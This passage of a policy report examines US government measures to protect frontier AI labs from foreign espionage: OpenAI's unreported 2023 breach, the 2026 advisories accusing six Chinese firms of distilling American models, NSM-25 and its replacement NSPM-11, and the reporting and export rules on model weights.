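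The number of people the government had available for this work is harder to determine. In 2025, CISA lost roughly a third of its staff and the FBI moved many agents to immigration enforcement. Neither change was aimed at AI companies, and outreach to a few labs may take only a handful of people, so the effect could have been small. MeriTalk reported that CISA still had only an acting director, Nick Andersen, when it signed the September 2026 advisory.

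In June 2026, NSPM-11 directed the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to Defense One's *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). This suggests that the White House did not think the existing relationships were deep enough.

### The breach that OpenAI kept to itself

Companies also have information the government needs, and in a voluntary system they decide whether to share it. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology, but did not get into the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told the board, and told staff at a meeting in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen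 in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024).

They had two reasons, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and the executives did not consider the breach a threat to national security because they believed he was a private individual with no known connection to a foreign government.

OpenAI did not announce the breach because it involved no customer data, and the laws that require companies to disclose breaches mostly protect personal information. That was a poor reason for not calling the FBI, since a foreign intelligence service would probably have preferred the engineers' discussions to a list of subscribers.

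OpenAI's belief that the hacker was acting alone is a better reason, but the company was not well placed to be sure of it. A company can see what an intruder did on its own network, but the FBI and NSA may know whether the same person has broken into other companies or who has been paying him. A hacker with no government ties can also sell what he took to a government. Still, OpenAI may have been right, and nothing made public since appears to connect the hacker to a foreign state.

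Fortune (2024) reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager at the company, sent its board a memo after the breach. He argued that the company was not doing enough to keep the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

OpenAI, then probably the best-known AI company in the world, told its staff about the breach roughly three months before the FBI official described the bureau's relationship with AI companies as productive. If the official was including OpenAI, that relationship did not lead the company to report the breach.

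A lab's decision not to report an intrusion also harms others. FBI agents who never hear of the intrusion can't warn the next lab about the same person or notice that three unexplained incidents at three companies look alike. Officials who later try to judge how often hackers break into AI labs will underestimate it, and nobody can estimate by how much.

Companies are also likely to report the cases that suit them. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Anthropic announced that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That spring both companies gave classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, mainly about the hacking abilities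 of their new models, and also discussed distillation, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. These disclosures were useful to the government, but they also made foreign competitors look dishonest and strengthened the case for acting against them. A lab that reports a break-in to its own network gets no such benefit and risks lawsuits, bad press and an investigation it does not control.

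Compulsory reporting would catch some of these cases, but it is difficult to design. If companies had to report every intrusion, the FBI would spend its time on trivial ones. If they had to report only threats to national security, OpenAI could still have decided in 2023 that its breach posed no such threat, and so not reported it. Some companies might also look less hard for intruders if finding one created a legal duty to report it.

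### From "industrial-scale" to six names

The government's public warnings became much more specific in 2026. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent the heads of federal departments and agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. He wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate campaigns to distil American frontier models. He promised to share information with AI companies, including "the tactics employed and actors involved", help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them.

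Kratsios also said the administration would explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but he announced no sanctions, as The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* noted. The trade magazine Security Management asked the White House for more details of its work with companies and got no reply. Writers at Lawfare said they loved "a little governmental fist-shaking" but doubted the plan would frighten Chinese labs. President Trump was due to meet President Xi three weeks later, so the memo may have been partly a bargaining move.

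On 24 April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In July, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026), Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The 8 September advisory (AA26-251A) also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed which American models each of the six companies had allegedly used.

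The agencies traced the campaigns back to at least late 2024. They wrote that Moonshot had drawn on OpenAI's GPT-4o for its earlier Kimi K2 model, and that Alibaba had used Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to make its own models better at software engineering and customer service. MiniMax had redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies took this as a sign that MiniMax had prepared in advance.

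The agencies' boldest claim was that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are weak evidence for it. The agencies cite billions of tokens, whereas DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion. Ten billion tokens would be less than a tenth of one percent of that. This small share doesn't refute the claim, because developers mostly use a stronger model's answers late in training, when a small amount of good data can improve a model a great deal. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, which only the Chinese companies could do.

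The section on DeepSeek has other problems. The agencies listed American models that they said the company used to train V3 and its reasoning model, R1. Besides the two that came out too late for the stated period, most of the others, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later that year, but they did not say so. They also called DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data, but they gave no estimate of their own. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

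### What the agencies asked the labs to do

The first of the advisory's three recommendations was that labs get better at detecting unusual prompts, accounts and networks, and customers whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription. This is ordinary security practice, and the largest labs were already doing some of it, since they could not otherwise have made their disclosures in February.

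The agencies also recommended that labs subtly change their answers to suspected distillers. A lab might give such an account less thorough reasoning, or vary the style of its answers, to make them less useful as training data. The agencies advised against telling the account holder, who would otherwise go elsewhere, but wanted labs to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. A large business customer or someone running a benchmark can look a lot like a distiller. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that an ordinary customer mistaken for a distiller gets worse answers with no way of knowing it. Because the agencies published the advice, every heavy user now has some reason to wonder whether this is happening to them. A lab could reduce the harm by limiting the measure to accounts with several independent signs of fraud,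 though it would then miss more distillers.

The remaining recommendation was to share intelligence among model developers, cloud platforms and the resellers that offer many models through one service. Combining their records may show that a campaign is larger than it looks to any one company. SecureWorld observed that the agencies did not say who should organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would have. Kratsios had promised in April to help companies coordinate, so it is disappointing that the advisory five months later went no further on this point.

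| | FBI call, July 2023 | Five Eyes summit, October 2023 | White House memo, April 2026 | Joint advisory, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Foreign adversaries and nation states | The Chinese government | Foreign entities "principally based in China" | Six named companies, likely with the Chinese government's awareness |
| Method | Recruitment, investment and illegal acquisition | Hacking, insiders, investment and joint research | Distillation | Distillation, with the target models listed for each company |
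| Period | Growing, no dates | Recent years | Under way at the time | Since at least late 2024 |
| Advice to companies | None reported | Five general principles | Best practices to follow | Detect, alter responses, share intelligence |

The 2026 warnings are more useful than those of 2023, partly because officials became more willing to talk and partly because the evidence was easier to share. Distillers leave traces on the American companies' own computers, and several of those companies had already published what they found, so the agencies could give a lot of detail without exposing a spy or an intercepted message. The biggest labs probably learned least from the advisory, since some of the evidence was presumably theirs, but smaller developers and cloud resellers may have learned more. There seems to be no comparable public warning about attempts to steal weights or recruit insiders at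 AI labs, where the evidence is more likely to come from secret sources.

### China's answer

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 9 September, in more detail than the foreign ministry had. Its spokesperson called the accusations groundless and said that distillation was a neutral technique that companies everywhere used, including American ones, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson accused the United States of applying a double standard, since some American companies had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models on a large scale. The spokesperson also said that China would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms, but that it was willing to discuss AI in the dialogue the two presidents had agreed to hold.

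The Chinese-language report, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), includes a sharper complaint. The spokesperson said the United States had tied the interests of a few companies and their investors to national security and interfered in normal business by having security agencies issue the advisory. The spokesperson also accused some American AI companies of abusing their market position by writing broad geographic restrictions into their user agreements.

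The charge of a double standard is weaker than it looks, because the spokesperson was talking about open models. Their developers publish the weights, often under licences that allow others to build on them, whereas the American labs forbid customers to use their outputs to train competing models. The complaint about geographic restrictions is stronger. A Chinese developer willing to pay for Claude and follow the rules could not do so, because Anthropic does not sell to companies in China. That does not entitle anyone to open accounts under false names, but the rule the Chinese companies allegedly broke also keeps them out of a market.

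The ministry did not deny that the six companies had queried American models at scale. None of the six responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

### Whether distillation is espionage

Some news outlets have called the campaigns espionage, as in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. The agencies were more careful, calling the campaigns "malicious" and writing that the companies had violated the labs' terms of use, which is ordinarily a civil matter.

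The crime of economic espionage requires a trade secret, and it is not clear that there is one here. A model's answers are hardly secret, since the lab sells them to anyone with an account. The hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer is more likely to qualify, because labs deliberately keep it from customers. The agencies accused DeepSeek of trying to extract this reasoning.

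A prosecutor would also have to show that the company got the secret by improper means. The federal trade-secret statute counts misrepresentation as improper but exempts reverse engineering, which includes buying a product and studying how it behaves. A distiller that pays for a subscription in its own name looks like a reverse engineer, much more so than one that opens thousands of accounts under false names.

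The hardest thing to prove would be that the distiller intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that the distillation would do so. The agencies said only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, and SecureWorld noted that this was an inference and that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. In Ding's case, Judge Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence of such intent or knowledge, even though Ding had copied thousands of pages of confidential files. On the public evidence, distillation does not meet the legal definition of economic espionage, though some of it may be fraud or theft of trade secrets.

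Critics also question whether American labs are in a position to complain. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* pointed out that artists, authors and media organisations are suing the labs for training models on copyrighted work without permission. If a model may learn from a novelist's books without her consent, it is hard to explain why another model may not learn from the first one's answers. The labs can reply that the distillers broke a contract they had agreed to, which a company reading public web pages often has not done. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai described the affair as a technical dispute that Washington had turned into grounds for further technology controls.

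The best argument for treating distillation as a security problem applies whether or not it counts as espionage. A Just Security contributor argued that capabilities taken from American models spread among Chinese labs and could reach China's military and intelligence services without the original developers' safeguards. If this is right, the United States has a reason to hinder distillation even where it is legal, as it already does with the sale of advanced chips. The strength of that reason depends on how much Chinese models gain from distillation, and the advisory has less evidence for this than for its other claims.

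The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April 2026. The bill would create a category of "model extraction attacks" separate from espionage, so the government could act without first proving in court that a company had stolen a secret or worked for the Chinese state. The executive branch would have 180 days to identify the attackers and would publish a list. It could then choose to freeze their property. Industry groups objected that cloud providers would face heavy compliance burdens from checking whether they were doing business with a listed company or one of its affiliates.

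## Directing the intelligence agencies: the October 2024 memorandum

The government can warn a lab about a particular hacking group only if an intelligence agency has been watching that group. American agencies have more possible targets than they can cover, so they choose according to how the president and his officials rank those targets. In section 3.2 of NSM-25, issued on 24 October 2024, President Biden ordered a review of that ranking, along with two other measures against foreign spying on American AI. The section fills about one of the memorandum's 21 printed pages. Most of the rest deals with testing AI models for dangerous abilities and with the government's own use of AI.

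### The threat and the policy

Section 3.2 begins with the judgement that foreign states "almost certainly" want to obtain American advances in AI and use them for their own national security. American intelligence analysts reserve "almost certainly" for likelihoods of 95 to 99%. A president doesn't have to follow their standards, but the drafters would have known how the agencies would read the phrase. The judgement is about what foreign states want, which is easier to be confident about than what they have managed to steal.

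The memorandum describes no specific theft and never mentions China by name, as CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* pointed out. But two weeks earlier, according to The Record's *White House unveils plan for US government to keep its edge*, OpenAI had published a report about an attack by Chinese state hackers who wanted to steal information from the company.

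Biden then declared a policy of protecting the AI intellectual property and related infrastructure of companies, universities and non-profit groups from foreign intelligence threats. Its stated purpose was to keep the American lead in the technology, and it included helping organisations outside government where necessary. Officials could use the policy to guide their decisions, but it set no specific tasks or deadlines.

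### How priorities steer collection

The first task concerned the President's Intelligence Priorities, the document in which a president tells the agencies which subjects matter most to him. The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on the President’s Intelligence Priorities* (2022), known as NSM-12, set out how to update it. The deputy heads of the national security departments meet at least every two years and recommend a new version. If they disagree, the department heads take up the dispute, and the president settles anything they can't resolve.

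ODNI, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, turns this document into the much more detailed National Intelligence Priorities Framework. In *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, called the framework "perhaps the single most important administrative tool" for managing American intelligence.

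ODNI's January 2021 directive, *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, sets the rules for the framework. A senior expert on each topic recommends how high it should rank. Agencies attach the topic's code to their collection requests and analysis programmes, and ODNI can use those records to check whether agencies are responding to the priorities. The director reports to the president on this every year. The rankings also inform budgets, so a topic that stays near the top should eventually get more people.

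Suppose officials moved foreign spying on American AI companies to the top of the intelligence priorities. An NSA manager might have one team of Chinese linguists and two requests for it, one about hackers who seem to be after a lab's model weights and the other about a trade negotiation. The new ranking would give her a reason to assign the team to the hackers, and the people working on the trade negotiation would have to wait. The ranking would not give the NSA access to the hackers' network if it had none already.

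NSM-12 also provides a faster way to respond to an emerging threat. After consulting the national security adviser, the director of national intelligence can raise any topic to "Priority 1" for up to 180 days at a time. The government could therefore have concentrated on AI theft without NSM-25, but whether it did is not public.

### The review of priorities

Biden gave the National Security Council staff and ODNI 90 days to review both documents and recommend changes that would improve the "identification and assessment" of foreign intelligence threats to American AI and closely related industries, such as chip design and production.

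This required officials to give advice, which the president or his advisers could reject. It did not require any agency to collect intelligence. The wording also concerns finding out who threatens the companies and how seriously, which is a necessary first step but does not stop a theft.

Sam Howell, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained why the drafters might have included the chip industry. She wrote in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a collection of its staff's comments on the memorandum, that Chinese efforts to steal chip secrets had intensified after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Commercial interests used to drive most of this espionage, but she thought China's wish for self-reliance had probably become the larger motive.

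Her evidence was a marked rise in lawsuits against Chinese entities and anecdotal reports from several large chip companies. The rise in lawsuits is ambiguous, because companies may have become more willing to sue. But her explanation is plausible, because a country that can't buy a technology has more reason to steal it. If she is right, export controls make counterintelligence harder, so the two have to go together.

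### The supply-chain list

ODNI had 180 days to identify "critical nodes" in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. It had to work with the Departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and with other intelligence agencies where appropriate. The same agencies then had to take all appropriate and lawful steps to reduce the risks, a duty with no end date.

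The memorandum did not define "node". The obvious candidates are the few factories that can make the most advanced chips, the suppliers of their machines and memory, and the largest data centres. A lab's storage for model weights might count too, but an official could reasonably have left it out. The order covered sabotage as well as theft, since a foreign state could slow American developers by damaging a chip factory, even if it gained no technology.

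Michael Depp, also of CNAS, thought this kind of risk got relatively little attention because much of the supply chain runs through allied countries. He mentioned recent Israeli supply-chain attacks, presumably the booby-trapped pagers that had exploded in Lebanon the month before, and the danger of bad weather stopping production. A storm at a critical factory could do as much damage as sabotage, but the order covered only threats from foreign actors.

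This was the most practical of the three measures because it called for a specific product and required agencies to act on it. Its weakness was the phrase "as appropriate", which let each department decide how much to do.

### Testing the term "critical technical artifacts"

Section 3.2 also warned that foreign actors could obtain critical technical artifacts, meaning information that would make a model's capabilities substantially cheaper to copy or use. This information is usually about one model or a group of related models.

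Model weights qualify because the definition names them. It makes no exception for old or weak models, or for weights the developer has already published, although guarding published weights would be pointless.

A training recipe is a harder case. Suppose an engineer leaves a lab with a document that lists the data mixture, the order of the training stages and the settings for the lab's newest model. A rival would still have to pay for the computing to train a copy, but it could skip many of the experiments that led to the recipe, which can be expensive. The document probably qualifies, since it concerns one model and would save the rival a lot of money.

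If the document instead described a method that makes any model cheaper to train, it would fit the definition less well, even though it might be worth more to the thief. Janet Egan of CNAS welcomed the term because she read it as including algorithms. The definition does not mention algorithms, and the clause on foreign investment lists algorithmic improvements separately, so the drafters probably meant something narrower. However, the word "usually" in the definition leaves some room for her reading, and the code that carries out an algorithm could itself count.

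A published paper can also save developers a great deal of money. In 2017 Google researchers published the design on which today's language models are based, and every later developer benefited. It makes more sense to treat such a paper as outside the term, even though the definition does not require secrecy, because the paper is not specific to one model and a rival who can download it gains nothing by stealing it. A lab's unpublished draft about its own new model could qualify until the lab published it.

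The memorandum does not specify how large a saving is "substantial". This had little practical effect, because the term "critical technical artifacts" appears in only two operative places: a general sentence that the government must guard against these risks, and the instruction on foreign investment. No agency had to inventory such artifacts or tell a lab which of its files qualified.

### The instruction on foreign investment

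Biden told CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, to consider, as appropriate, whether a deal under review would give a foreign actor access to a company's AI secrets. For example, the committee might review a foreign fund's bid for a small stake in a lab and a board seat with access to unpublished research. The instruction covered training methods and hardware as well as model weights, and it had no deadline.

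The instruction gave the committee another factor to consider but did not increase its powers. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, described it as a regulatory mechanism to ban harmful transactions, which is somewhat misleading because the mechanism already existed.

It also did not match the threat described just before it, "gray-zone" methods such as forced technology transfer. Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024), in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development*, read the instruction as covering deals that expose AI secrets through these methods. The committee can help when a foreign investor is buying into an American company, but usually not when a foreign government requires an American lab to share technology as a condition of doing business there, because no one is buying a stake in the lab.

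### A stronger summary than the text

In its *Fact Sheet* (2024), issued the same day, the White House described these measures in stronger terms than the public text supports. It said the memorandum made collection on competitors' operations against the American AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority" and directed agencies to give developers the timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information they needed to protect their inventions.

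National security adviser Jake Sullivan made both claims in a speech at the National Defense University (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). He added that the new priority would mean "more resources and more personnel" for countering the threat. Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024) and GovCIO Media's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI* then attributed the fact sheet's claims to the memorandum itself.

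The public text contains neither order. The fact sheet announces a priority, but section 3.2 calls for a review and recommendations. On information for developers, the section states only a general policy of providing appropriate assistance where necessary.

Two other clauses in the memorandum come closer to a duty to warn a lab, but neither creates one. Section 3.3(h)(ii) directed the Defense Department, CISA, the FBI and the NSA to publish unclassified guidance on known AI cybersecurity vulnerabilities and threats "where appropriate". This is general advice that foreign hackers could also read, and it need not cover threats such as a foreign recruiter approaching a lab's staff. Section 3.3(e)(iv) made the AI Safety Institute the government's channel for telling a developer that its model could seriously harm public safety. Such a message would concern what the model can do, so a lab could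 receive one without learning that anyone was trying to steal the model.

A classified annex may explain the difference. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), a senior official told reporters that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats". The memorandum lists adversaries' use of AI, which is different from theft, as only one example of what the annex covers.

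Sullivan's position also makes his claim more credible. Under ODNI's directive, the president and the national security adviser choose the top-tier priorities, so Biden and Sullivan could have added spying on AI companies to them, either in the annex or in a separate decision. Alternatively, White House staff may have described the result they expected from the review as if it had already happened. If spying on AI companies was already a top priority, part of the review was unnecessary, although officials would still have had to work out the detailed topics under that priority.

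The annex is a less convincing explanation for the missing order on information for developers. The government had little reason to hide a duty to help companies, since companies that knew about it would have been more likely to ask for help. The fact sheet probably overstated this point, or at least presented a general policy as an instruction.

### How outsiders read it

Supporters mostly argued that frontier models cost far more to build than to steal. CSIS wrote that it would make little sense to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on such models if China could steal them through espionage at trivial expense. Bill Drexel of CNAS similarly said that the models take huge amounts of time, energy and capital to build but are easy to store, move and steal. Egan added that data centres probably could not fend off a sophisticated state without more help from the national security agencies.

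This is a good argument for government help, because a company pays for its own security while the whole country bears some of the loss if a rival state copies its model. The argument supports the aim of section 3.2 better than it supports the section's measures. CSIS concluded from Sullivan's speech that the memorandum extended American counterintelligence to the main AI companies, but the public text does not go that far.

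CSIS's example of the danger is also an awkward fit for the review of priorities, which concerned foreign intelligence threats. In 2022 a criminal group broke into Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, and took source code, chip design information, and the usernames and passwords of more than 71,000 employees. The case showed that a leading technology company could lose valuable secrets, but better intelligence on Chinese spies would not necessarily have helped Nvidia against criminals.

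Most criticism of NSM-25 was about other provisions. The American Civil Liberties Union complained that the security agencies were "left to police themselves" in their use of AI, as Parrish and colleagues reported. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, found the memorandum fairly comprehensive, according to GZERO Media, but worried that the Biden administration's wider efforts to control AI would slow its adoption by businesses.

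Hardly anyone seems to have objected to protecting American AI from spies, which may be one reason commentators paid little attention to how modest the orders were.

Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, who generally favoured the memorandum, wrote that carrying out its ambitions across agencies that often resist reform would be much harder than putting them on paper. He thought success would take years of pressure from the top. He added that any deadline after 20 January 2025 would depend on whether the next administration chose to take up the work.

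### What happened at the deadlines

All the deadlines in section 3.2 fell after Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. The 90 days for the review of priorities ended on 22 January, and the 180 days for the supply-chain list ended on 22 April. Biden's officials could have finished the review early, but the new administration would still have decided what to do with the recommendations.

The memorandum also required several agencies to report their progress to the president within 270 days, by 21 July 2025, and then every year for at least five years. ODNI had to include what it had done under the classified annex.

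| Task in NSM-25 | Who had to do it | Deadline | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review intelligence priorities and recommend changes | National Security Council staff and ODNI | 22 January 2025 | No published recommendations or confirmation |
| List critical points in the AI supply chain and the ways to attack them | ODNI with five departments and other agencies | 22 April 2025 | No published list or confirmation |
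| Reduce the supply-chain risks | The same agencies | Ongoing | No published account under this order |
| Consider access to AI secrets in foreign investments | CFIUS | None | No published account of how it applied the instruction |
| Report on progress | ODNI and other agencies | 21 July 2025, then yearly | No published report from ODNI |

Shortly before the change of government, Shaw (2025) wrote in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day and that its significance had become unclear. Trump revoked the executive order behind it that day but left the memorandum in place, so the agencies still had to meet its deadlines. But they had good reason to wait, because on 23 January 2025 Trump ordered a review of the policies that had come out of the revoked order, including NSM-25.

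No public evidence shows that ODNI or the National Security Council staff delivered the recommendations or the list. This is only weak evidence that they did not, because officials could have completed both without an announcement. Both would probably have been classified, since a list of the best ways to sabotage the AI supply chain would help anyone planning to do it.

ODNI's public statements from the time emphasised other subjects. Six days after the second deadline, ODNI's *First 100 Days* (2025) announced that the new director, Tulsi Gabbard, had redirected intelligence efforts towards securing the southern border and finding migrants with links to terrorism, and had recognised drug cartels and transnational gangs as a top national security threat. This shows how quickly a new administration can change its intelligence agencies' focus, regardless of what an earlier president called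 a top priority, but it does not show that the agencies neglected AI theft, since they can work on more than one subject.

### What replaced it

Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" in NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. The supply-chain list had been due more than 13 months earlier, so the rescission can't explain any failure to deliver it on time.

In the White House text, Trump gave reasons unrelated to espionage, accusing previous administrations of slowing the adoption of AI with undue bureaucracy and encouraging dangerous dependence on single vendors. Critics of the new memorandum also focused mainly on other issues. The privacy group EPIC, for example, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

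The provisions against foreign spying ended with the rest of the memorandum. NSPM-11 does not define critical technical artifacts, give CFIUS instructions or order a list of weak points in the supply chain. CFIUS kept its legal powers, so it could still ask about model weights or training methods when it reviewed a deal.

Any changes that officials had already made to the intelligence priorities may also have survived, because those priorities rested on NSM-12, which NSPM-11 does not mention. If ODNI raised the ranking of espionage against AI companies in 2025, NSPM-11 did not clearly lower it.

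Section 4(e) of NSPM-11 requires the director of national intelligence to prioritise intelligence collection and analysis on foreign AI technologies, on how foreigners use AI, and on foreign AI policies that threaten American security or competitiveness. The secretary of state must develop a strategy for working with allies against these threats and sharing the findings with them where appropriate.

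This order is firmer than the one in NSM-25 because it tells the director to prioritise the work rather than only make recommendations, but it has no deadline and covers a different subject. Under section 4(e), an agency might try to learn how capable DeepSeek's next model will be and which chips the company is using to train it. Under the approach Biden's officials described, it would try to learn whether Chinese hackers were planning to break into OpenAI.

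The two subjects partly overlap. An agency that found out how a Chinese company had trained its model might discover that the company had used stolen code or distilled an American model. But agencies usually get such evidence after the loss, and a lab needs to hear about the hackers beforehand. An analyst who followed only the new order could study Chinese AI well without ever looking for the people targeting American companies.

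China can also easily answer American complaints by pointing to Section 4(e), in which Trump publicly told US intelligence agencies to collect information on other countries' AI. American officials would again reply that spying for a government is different from stealing for its companies. The order is compatible with that distinction, because it provides for sharing the findings with allies and does not mention American companies. But its reference to "strategic competitiveness" makes the distinction harder for outsiders to see.

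NSPM-11 improved on the public text of NSM-25 in one respect, by listing threat intelligence among the things agencies may share with willing companies. Agencies would still need to collect that intelligence, and NSPM-11's public text does not specifically order them to look for foreign operations against the labs. Such an order could be in its classified annex, which was due by 3 September 2026.

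## Finding out how well AI labs are protected

An agency that learns of a foreign operation against a lab also needs to know how well the lab is protected, because a hacking group that one lab can easily keep out may seriously threaten another. Labs publish few details of their defences because the details would help an attacker. The government tried ordering the labs to report on their security, paying an outside firm to interview people who worked at them, and asking for voluntary access to their models. Only the order would have given officials this information about every leading lab, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

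### What Biden's order made companies report

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

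A company had to report who owned the model's weights and who possessed them. These may be different companies, since a lab can keep its weights on a cloud provider's servers, and a thief can target whichever is less careful. The company also had to describe the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the weights and kept sophisticated attackers from tampering with the training. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which people look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities.

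The order set no minimum standard of protection, so a lab that kept its weights on a poorly guarded server could have complied by disclosing that.

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

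Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, which is meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. As Commerce explained in the Federal Register (2024), the act lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of industry's capabilities. The order used only the power to demand reports, so officials would have had to take the labs' descriptions of their security largely on trust.

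The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that this stretched the act beyond its text and history, because disclosure had little to do with producing or stockpiling goods. The objection looks weak against a single survey, since the act expressly allows the government to collect information for industry studies. It is stronger against a requirement to keep reporting on safety tests indefinitely.

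### Whether anyone filed a report

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. Each quarter, a company would tell BIS about any training run above the threshold that it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, including some about how the company protected its weights, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

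BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal asked about cybersecurity mainly because the armed forces could not rely on a model that an enemy might disable or manipulate. It mentioned theft only briefly. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) put more weight on security in general. In it, Under Secretary Alan Estevez said the reports would help the government understand the "capabilities and security" of the most advanced systems.

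BIS wrote in the proposed rule that it had collected information from companies through the survey, and it excused those that had already answered in full from answering again. The White House (2024) said in October 2024 that companies had notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) gave the same list.

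Neither list includes the protection of weights. BIS described the survey as covering the order's requirements, so the labs probably answered questions about protecting weights, but there is no public confirmation. BIS also does not appear to have published how many companies replied or what it concluded about their security.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), before BIS had finalized the rule. Commerce may still have the answers from 2024, but they would be of limited use now because the labs have since grown a great deal and presumably changed their security.

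### The export rule on model weights

Five days before the revocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published another rule that went further, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, so a company would need a licence or an exception to send them to any other country. The rule did not cover models whose developers had published the weights, as the law firm Akin noted in *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

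The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that storing model weights abroad increased the risk of theft, even in an allied country with good export controls. But it accepted that American companies might need to keep models abroad to serve customers there, so it let companies apply for advance approval of their foreign data centres, under conditions it set out in an annex.

Some of the conditions were familiar from government computing. An accredited outside assessor had to certify every year that the data centre met a demanding federal security standard, and BIS could see the certificate. The operator had to run a programme against insider threats, and the server areas could not have windows.

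The conditions for the weights themselves required the operator to store them on devices that no other organisation used. It also had to work out how fast data needed to flow through each connection to the weights, and block anything faster. If the permitted speed would still let someone copy the weights within six months, the connection could offer only a few closely defined functions, such as answering customers' questions.

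For example, a thief could copy one terabyte of model weights in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second, which is much slower than a home internet connection. Most useful connections would therefore have to be restricted. The advantage of a speed limit is that it can slow a thief who is already in the network, whether a hacker or an employee.

These were the most detailed requirements for protecting weights that the government wrote in this period, but they applied only to companies that wanted approval for data centres abroad, so a lab that kept its weights in the United States did not have to follow them.

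Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to meet the main security conditions. On 13 May Commerce announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Commerce said the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The announcement did not mention the protections for weights, which seem to have been dropped along with the rest of the rule and not because anyone had objected to them.

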